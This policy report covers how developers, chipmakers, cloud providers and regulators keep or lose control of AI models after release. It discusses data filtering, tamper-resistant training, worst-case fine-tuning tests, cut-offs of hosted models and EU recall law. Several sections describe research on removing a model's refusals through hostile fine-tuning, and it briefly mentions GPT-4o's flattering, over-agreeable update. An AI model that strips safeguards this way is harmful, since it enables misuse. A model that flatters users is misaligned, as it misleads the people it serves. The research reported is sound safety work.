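The third method puts the expiry date in the chip. The chip counts down time or the number of calculations, and slows down or stops when the count reaches zero. To keep using it normally, the owner needs a new authorisation, signed by whoever controls the scheme and valid only for that chip.

Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed could prevent uses that the other methods cannot. A thief who copied a model's weights, or someone who downloaded published ones, would still need working chips to run them. But the chips cannot distinguish one model or purpose from another, so refusing to renew a hospital's licences because of one dangerous model would also stop its scheduling software and every other program that used those chips.

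The chipmaker, or a government that supervised it, would hold the power, and a model's developer would have to ask one of them to act. The scheme also needs new chips that store their counter where the owner cannot reset it and reject altered versions of their own control software. It would not cover chips already in use unless their makers had built in suitable protections.

Researchers have proposed renewable authorisation mainly as a way to enforce export controls on AI chips, and chips are not normally sold with it. In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, arguing that attackers could exploit the switches.

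An isolated network is less of an obstacle here, because someone can carry the authorisation in on a memory stick. The customer may want a large reserve of authorisations so that a late delivery does not stop its work, but a site that holds a year's supply can run its chips for a year, whatever the issuer decides in the meantime.

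## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Encryption and expiring keys work only while the developer controls who can unlock the weights. Once it has published them in usable form, it cannot patch, recall, monitor or revoke the copies on its own. It can shape what the model is able to do by how it trains and tests the model before release. After release, the companies that store, run or build on the model have some control.

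Casper and colleagues divide the technical work into five parts: choosing the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after deliberate tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where it goes. They do not expect any safeguard to be permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power can undo all of them. A developer can only hope to make this too laborious for most attackers.

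### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Before training a model, a developer can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to output dangerous information it has learned, but a model trained on filtered data should lack that information, so an attacker who removes its refusals would gain little.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) They trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a suspect list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In a milder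 version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which lowered the share removed in that stage to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests and did no better than chance on one of the two main biology tests. The team then fine-tuned them on the missing subject, using 305 million tokens (words and word fragments). The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

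Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing. The public data sets and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and were deliberately harmless substitutes for dangerous material. They also acknowledge that a better attack than theirs might succeed sooner.

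The protection weakens further when someone supplies the missing text during use. The filtered models did well when the team gave them a question along with the summary of a biology paper that answered it. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself. A second safeguard, added after training, blocked much of this but failed against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An attacker who can find the paper can also read it without a model, so the extra danger may be modest. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a filtered model with a search engine is as useful as an unfiltered one on a long, realistic task.

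OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. For this model, the company reused an older filter for hazardous material and cut several biology data sets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut to biology data. Casper and colleagues cite this as a sign that the results of filtering depend on how a developer does it. One likely reason for OpenAI's weaker result is that half of a large collection still contains most of its facts, while *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter could find.

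Newer methods try to leave the model knowing even less about dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which spares more of the harmless text. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When they filtered whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation.

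Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring a model of about a billion weights to normal performance on medical papers then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty books. The advantage was threefold in their smallest model and grew with size. It is unknown whether it keeps growing in models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model they trained.

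Maiwald and colleagues got less encouraging results when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on most other tasks, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the expense that O'Brien and colleagues count on. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

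Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. A model needs detailed facts to help with a pathogen, but it can insult or flatter people without any specialist documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why other teams had mixed results when they filtered out toxic text. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity, because a model that knows nothing about attacks may be of little use to defenders.

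### Training a model to resist tampering

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, even by accident. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. Some methods aim to keep the model refusing however an attacker trains it. Others aim to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so the result is useless to the attacker.

Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when outside teams attack them. This is partly because a developer has to choose its defence before release, while an attacker can study the released model for as long as they like before choosing an attack.

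Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 defences, most of them published since 2025, and applied six to four open-weight models. They then ran the same attack for longer than usual, in 72 runs with different settings. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as an undefended one.

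Some defences were stronger than others. One kept harmful answers low on one of the four models throughout, and in several runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's other abilities. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay attackers but do not stop them. A delay has some value against a curious amateur but little against a criminal group that can leave a computer running overnight.

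*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For every model, at least one kind of tampering made it comply with most harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Developers of open models should therefore assume that anyone who wants to can remove a model's refusals, and judge the release by what the model could do without them.

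### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this assumption before it released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible and measured the result. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the refusals almost completely, with little loss of general ability, and then trained one version to excel at biology and another at cybersecurity.

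They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests run with SecureBio, an outside group | No better than o3 on any test; neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints |
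| With open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the best of the group after hostile training, but on most tests another open model was already at or near the level of gpt-oss as released | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after this hostile training. The results contributed to the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models. They had not given the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

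The study is a good model for other developers because it measured what an attacker could build, not just whether the released version refused harmful requests. But OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, also chose the threshold and ran most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues did not try adding the filtered documents back through further large-scale training, which they acknowledge might have made the model more capable. The result also becomes outdated, because people can now combine the same weights with better search tools, data and training methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

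Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, but few developers report doing it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only gpt-oss's documentation described such a test. Six mentioned some kind of safety filtering or data selection. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing the model, although developers may do more than they document.

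### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few testers, then to paying customers through an API, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming has come up. Z.AI did roughly this with GLM-5.3.

In the early stages, the developer keeps control only if the weights stay on its servers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

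Some techniques fall between an API and full publication. A developer can split a model so that part of it runs on the user's machine and the rest on a server. The user needs the server to get an answer, so the developer can still cut off access. However, communication between the two parts slows the model down, and a user might manage to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how difficult this would be for a large model. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, could in principle keep a distributed model locked, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the leading open models have thousands of times as many.

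*Beyond the Binary* proposes tying each increase in access to evidence of safety. It also notes that the main weakness of leaving this to individual companies is that one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer's delay protects the public only until a less careful rival releases a similar model.

### Tracing a model and its descendants

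After a model's weights are published, people may need to find out whether a product contains that model or another one. Suppose a household robot recommends a poisonous mixture of cleaning products, and its maker will not disclose where it got the model. If investigators can link the robot to a published model with a known fault, they can check other products that use the model for the same fault and warn the owners.

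A developer can prepare for this by giving the model a fingerprint. It might train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, which an investigator could ask the robot. It might instead hide a faint pattern in the weights, but an investigator would need the weight file to check for it.

Watermarks help people recognise text or pictures as the work of a particular model. Anyone with a copy of the model can leave out a watermark that separate software adds, so some developers train the watermark into the weights instead. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary changes, such as compression or further fine-tuning, made these trained-in watermarks undetectable.

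Heritage tests need no preparation by the developer. They compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one model descends from the other, since independently trained models differ in ways that related models do not. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. Most current methods also work poorly on models that combine several parents or that learned by imitating another model's answers.

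A developer could publish a provenance record for a model, using a cryptographic proof to show how it trained the model. The proof could show, for example, that the developer left out a certain type of data, without revealing other details of the training. A company choosing which model to download could then check a safety claim before relying on it. Generating such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

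These detection methods can support a recall, a lawsuit or a request to a website, but they do not stop a copy from running. They also need something to examine, and a criminal who keeps a model on a private computer and shares only the finished scam message gives investigators very little to work with. Filtering and tamper-resistant training can prevent some misuse, but they provide no information about who is attempting it.

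### Sites, cloud providers and firms that build on the model

A model-hosting site can delete a file, which ends new downloads from that site. This matters because most people look for models in a few well-known places. But the site has to find the file first, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules. People can download thousands of text models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

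Deleted models also tend to reappear. Meta asked websites to take down the leaked LLaMA weights, but people kept sharing them directly with one another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users soon moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. Both removals made the files somewhat harder to find but did not affect existing copies.

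Cloud providers can do more, because a company that serves a published model from its own servers has all four powers over that service. If the original developer discovers a dangerous fault, it could protect many users within a day by calling the largest providers, provided that they agree to act or a court orders them to.

A provider that only rents out computers has less information, because the customer chooses the software. The provider may not know which model is running, let alone what people ask it. It can still close an account after a complaint or a court order, but the customer can then move the weights to another provider, perhaps in another country. The customer could not do this with a closed model that only its developer supplies.

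Firms that build products on published weights are often best placed to correct an accidental fault. A robot maker that downloaded the model can add a filter to its robots, replace the weights, or withdraw the product from sale, but only if it hears about the fault. The developer could keep a list of firms that want safety notices and publish each notice for everyone else. The notices would resemble the letters that medical device makers send to hospitals, except that joining the list would be optional and the developer could not check who had acted.

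### Which powers return, and to whom

The table covers the period after publication. "Partly" means that the power reaches only some copies or users.

| Measure | Prevents or detects | Patch | Recall | Monitor | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Prevents the model from learning some knowledge | No | No | No | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | Delays removal of safeguards | No | No | No | No |
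| Worst-case testing | Detects danger before release | No | No | No | No |
| Staged release | Both, until the weights are public | No | No | No | No |
| Fingerprints, watermarks and heritage tests | Detect | No | Partly, by finding affected products | Partly, by showing where a model or its output appears | Partly, as evidence for ending a licence |
| Provenance records | Detect false claims about training | No | No | No | No |
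| Action by hosting sites | Prevents new downloads from the site | Partly, by offering a corrected file | Partly, by removing the faulty one | Partly, through download counts | No |
| Action by a cloud provider that serves the model | Both | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, for its own service |
| Action by a firm that builds on the model | Both | Partly, if it can update its products | Partly, if it can reach its customers | Partly, if its products report back | Partly, if its products depend on its servers |

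If a power of control returns in full after publication, the cloud provider holds it, and the developer can only ask the provider to use it. No provider, site or firm can control someone who already has a copy and runs it on their own hardware. Only measures the developer took before publication can still help against that person, and data filtering has the best record among them.

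## Whether the power to cut users off is a danger in itself

Safety regulators worry that published weights can't be withdrawn, but this permanence attracts customers who fear losing a service they depend on. Whoever can cut users off from a hosted model also decides when to do so.

A developer might use this power to protect its profits, as critics of Deere feared with repair tools, or to settle a dispute over rights, as Amazon did in 2009 when it deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles. A government might order the developer to cut off foreign users. An intruder who got into the developer's update system could cut off every customer at once. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and thousands of organisations installed the updates because they came from their usual supplier.

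### Cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

| Customers cut off | Who decided | Notice | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, by Nayara's account | Staff lost email and Teams | Two days after a court took up the case |
| An Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft, under its terms of service | Six weeks of publicly announced review | The unit lost some cloud services | None reported |
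| Majority Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | Public announcement of new terms | Loss of access to Claude | None reported |
| All users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | None; same-day effect | Loss of both models | Some US organisations after two weeks, Fable 5's general users after 19 days |

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs a large Indian refinery, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, which hired the Indian firm Rediff for interim email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and tools despite Nayara's "fully paid-up licences", as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services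 to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. An American supplier had applied European sanctions to an Indian company, and Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of them in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

The Delhi High Court issued notice of the case on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday, before the hearing and without a ruling that the suspension was unlawful. The court left Nayara free to seek help again if the problem recurred, WorldECR (2025) later reported. Microsoft said it was still in talks with the EU about continuity of service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

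The practical harm seems to have been small. After Microsoft restored its services, Nayara said its business had continued without disruption and its data was intact, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Nayara's refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of storage and to shipowners ending their contracts after the sanctions.

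The Israeli case better supports the power to revoke access. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) announced a review by an outside law firm and noted that its terms prohibit this use. According to Lawfare, Microsoft found evidence that supported parts of the report, and on 25 September it disabled some subscriptions used by Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon because it had no access to the models it had delivered.

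Microsoft wrote the rule, appointed the reviewers and decided how much to switch off. It kept its wider relationship with Israel, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Rights groups thought it should have gone further, and Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes their request that it suspend other business contributing to abuses. Microsoft's own checks did not start the process, and the cut-off came fifty days after the newspaper's report.

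The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US put him under sanctions. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process that led to his disconnection. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, but in either case an official in The Hague seems to have lost his email account because of American sanctions.

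In September 2025, Anthropic barred firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, including China, wherever those firms operate. It gave national security as the reason. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access because of where its parent is based, regardless of its own conduct. The rule also protects Anthropic from rivals that might distil its models, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the motive was security and how much was commercial.

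### The government order against Fable 5

The US order of June 2026 affected far more people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

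Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Those who needed an ability that only the suspended models had stood to lose the most.

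Access returned in stages, partly by nationality. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

The government still helps decide who gets new models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By mid-July the government was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

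A developer that hosts its model can sincerely promise customers never to abuse its control, but that promise does not bind the government of the country where the developer is based.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Developers also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around the old model's style, and others had come to regard it as a companion. After many users complained, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

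On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The same share of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million people.

The evidence of harm to these people consists mostly of posts, petitions and interviews. They show that some users felt real grief, but they come from people who chose to come forward, so they are weak evidence of how common or lasting the distress was. Keeping the model may not have been kinder, either. Even after OpenAI rolled back the flattering update, GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing too readily, and the users most attached to it may have included those it was harming. A longer notice period would have helped users whether or not the model was harming them, since a person can prepare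 for the loss of a companion, or find support, more easily in three months than in two weeks.

When a model disappears, researchers lose a basis for comparing results. Suppose one team reports that a method makes a model solve 60% of a set of programming problems, and a second team gets 70% with a different method and a newer model. Without the old model, nobody can tell whether the method or the model made the difference. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University noted that about 100 papers had used it. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers, though they had no right to continued access.

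### CrowdStrike and the danger in the update channel

A supplier can disable its customers' machines by accident. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files describing new types of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

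CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that already had it crashed every time they started, too soon to receive a correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o more easily because its engineers could still reach the servers running the faulty version. A household robot that carries its model on board could fail the way the Windows machines did.

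Staged rollout limits this kind of damage. The supplier sends an update to a small share of machines, waits to see whether they still work, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines that failed and halted the update when they crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair. The company had tested new versions of its program in stages but had sent files like this one to everybody at once. It now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers choose how early to receive them.

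Rollback works best if the device keeps its previous version in a separate part of its memory and loads it automatically after, say, three failed starts, because the device may be unable to send a request for help.

Both remedies have drawbacks. When an update that blocks a new attack is released in stages, the last machines to receive it stay exposed until it arrives. Automatic checks also detect crashes much better than changes in behaviour. OpenAI rolled out its flattering update over two days, and the first users to get it kept chatting happily, so no alarm stopped the rollout. To catch faults like that, a developer has to know what to measure and wait longer between stages.

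### The sovereignty argument

After the Fable 5 order, Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) described world leaders' concern that American rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the words "wake-up call" in reporting the reaction. If a country's hospitals and ministries rely on a model hosted by a foreign company, another government can cut off their access in an afternoon. It can't do this to a model that runs on machines inside the country, at least if the country holds the weights in usable form.

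Many governments already build on published weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the US and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they built them.

| How the model was built | Projects |
|---|---|
| On an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| From scratch | 17 |
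| Both | 4 |

So more than half of these national models depend at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the policy specialist Saif Khan, speaking at a panel after the Fable 5 order, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones.

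Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the fear overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only legal tool the administration had. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. He is probably right that the order was not meant to coerce them, but European customers still lost access to the models. Reiners also reports that when the EU joined an American-led alliance on AI supply chains in June, its top request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, and that it did not get even an informal guarantee.

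### What a local copy does not protect

A downloaded model doesn't improve, and its owner may not always be able to get a newer one. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, perhaps even barring their public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By August Beijing was moving towards a three-tier system, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), in which developers would release basic models freely, put leading ones through a security review, and keep the most sensitive for use inside China.

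Draft Chinese export controls followed in October. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri considers what they would mean for countries seeking AI sovereignty and treats them as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the milder view that Beijing is not stopping releases now but is making clear that it can. The draft did not end open releases immediately, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

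Local copies also need AI chips, which most countries import. A US rule of November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A government that downloads a model to escape American control may still need an American licence to expand the data centre that runs it.

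Some critics think open-weight models deepen dependence. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models exchanges one dependency for another. An article in Lawfare compares the free weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia accepted such equipment and could not do without the resulting network. It needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. In this view, the weights are useless without chips, cloud services and tools, and users come to depend on the supplier for those.

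These objections are sound, but the dependencies differ greatly in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. If China stopped publishing models tomorrow, a ministry running Qwen would notice no change that day but fall behind over months or years. If the US stopped selling it chips, the chips already in its data centre would keep working until they failed, unless they needed renewed authorisation. A local copy does not make its owner independent, but it gives them much more time to find another supplier than a hosted customer gets.

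The protection also helps less when someone needs the best model. The cybersecurity leaders who protested in June wanted Fable 5 for its capabilities, and an open model several months behind might not have replaced it.

### Notice, escrow, appeal, pinned versions and a second supplier

Several remedies limit the power to cut users off without abolishing it, and each suits some threats better than others.

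| Remedy | Against a developer's own decision | Against a government order | Against a bad update | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Gives time to move | Only if the order allows a delay | Gives time to test | Common when developers retire models |
| Escrow of weights | Can replace the service | Only if the order cannot reach the custodian | Preserves a clean copy | Common for business software, apparently rare for leading AI models |
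| Appeal | Can restore access | If a court or reviewer can suspend the order | Too slow | Available through courts; seldom designed for AI |
| Pinned version | Prevents changes until retirement | No help | Keeps out new weights but not new filters | Common in APIs |
| Second supplier | Replaces the service | Only if the order does not cover both | Keeps some work going | Used by many businesses |

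Advance notice is the cheapest of these for a developer to offer. Anthropic's policy is to give API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. ChatGPT users got 15 days before the final withdrawal of GPT-4o. A longer notice period costs more because the developer has to keep servers running for a shrinking group of customers, but the developer can charge those customers more.

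Escrow goes further by having the supplier deposit its program with an independent custodian, who gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit would need to include the weights, the software that runs them and setup instructions. A small clinic would still have no computer powerful enough to run a large model, so the agreement might instead appoint another company to host it.

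The agreed release events need careful wording. If they include any withdrawal from the market, a developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous will cause its weights to be released. The agreement should exclude safety withdrawals, but the developer could then call any withdrawal a safety measure, so somebody else has to judge the claim. A custodian that holds several developers' weights would also attract thieves. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a withdrawn model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the promise gives customers no right to demand this.

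A second supplier avoids these difficulties and protects against bankruptcy as well as disputes. Nayara had another email provider within days. Replacing an AI model inside a complicated product takes longer. The Pentagon still had no finished replacement for Claude after seven months, so a customer needs to test the alternative in advance. The second supplier's location also matters. A European bank that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI in reserve would have had a working alternative in June 2026, but the same government has authority over both companies and soon limited access to OpenAI's newest model too.

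Appeal is the only remedy that tests whether a cut-off was justified. The Delhi case suggests it can work quickly, since Microsoft changed course two days after the court took an interest. An appeal is much harder when the rules are secret, as with the framework Conner describes. After the June order, Anthropic called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. A reviewer could use these scores to decide whether a suspension was proportionate, though the companies writing the scale are the ones that would face suspension.

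In the emergencies that O'Brien and colleagues have in mind, a developer or government may have to act within minutes, which leaves little time for notice and appeal beforehand. A law could allow an immediate suspension but make it lapse after, say, 14 days unless an independent reviewer had seen written reasons and confirmed it. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 would have come up for review by 26 June. The government would have had to put its evidence in writing, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests showing that weaker models found the same flaws. The reviewer might still have sided with the government, but foreign customers would have known why they had lost the model and when they might get it back.

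## Who must act, and who is liable, after handover

American recall law makes manufacturers of medical devices and cars correct dangerous products even when they no longer own them. Legislators have to decide whether a developer that can no longer reach its model should have the same duty. They can limit the duty to what the developer can still change, or impose it regardless of control and leave the developer to keep whatever control it needs to comply. The European Union combines both approaches in three laws that take effect in stages between 2025 and 2028.

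### Recall and withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A robot maker that builds its product on another company's model is therefore the provider of the finished system. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system for anything other than personal purposes.

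The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online guide to the Act, defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, not its success. Switching off a hosted system is a recall, and a letter asking customers to delete their copies apparently is too. The definition of recall fits household products badly because a family using a robot at home is not a deployer, although general EU product safety law has its own recall rules for consumer goods.

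The duty to act covers high-risk systems, which include those used for listed purposes such as hiring and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and deployers. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. The article makes no exception for providers without remote access, who would have to send letters and technicians instead.

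These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to request the recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
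| Corrective duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Corrective duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to avoid such changes. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 20 does not apply directly, so machinery law will set the AI requirements for factory robots instead.

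Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or Qwen, restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not specify how to recall a model whose weights are public.

### Open models under the AI Act

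The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and a description of the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. Meta restricts who can use Llama 3.2 and for what, which may disqualify it from the exemption.

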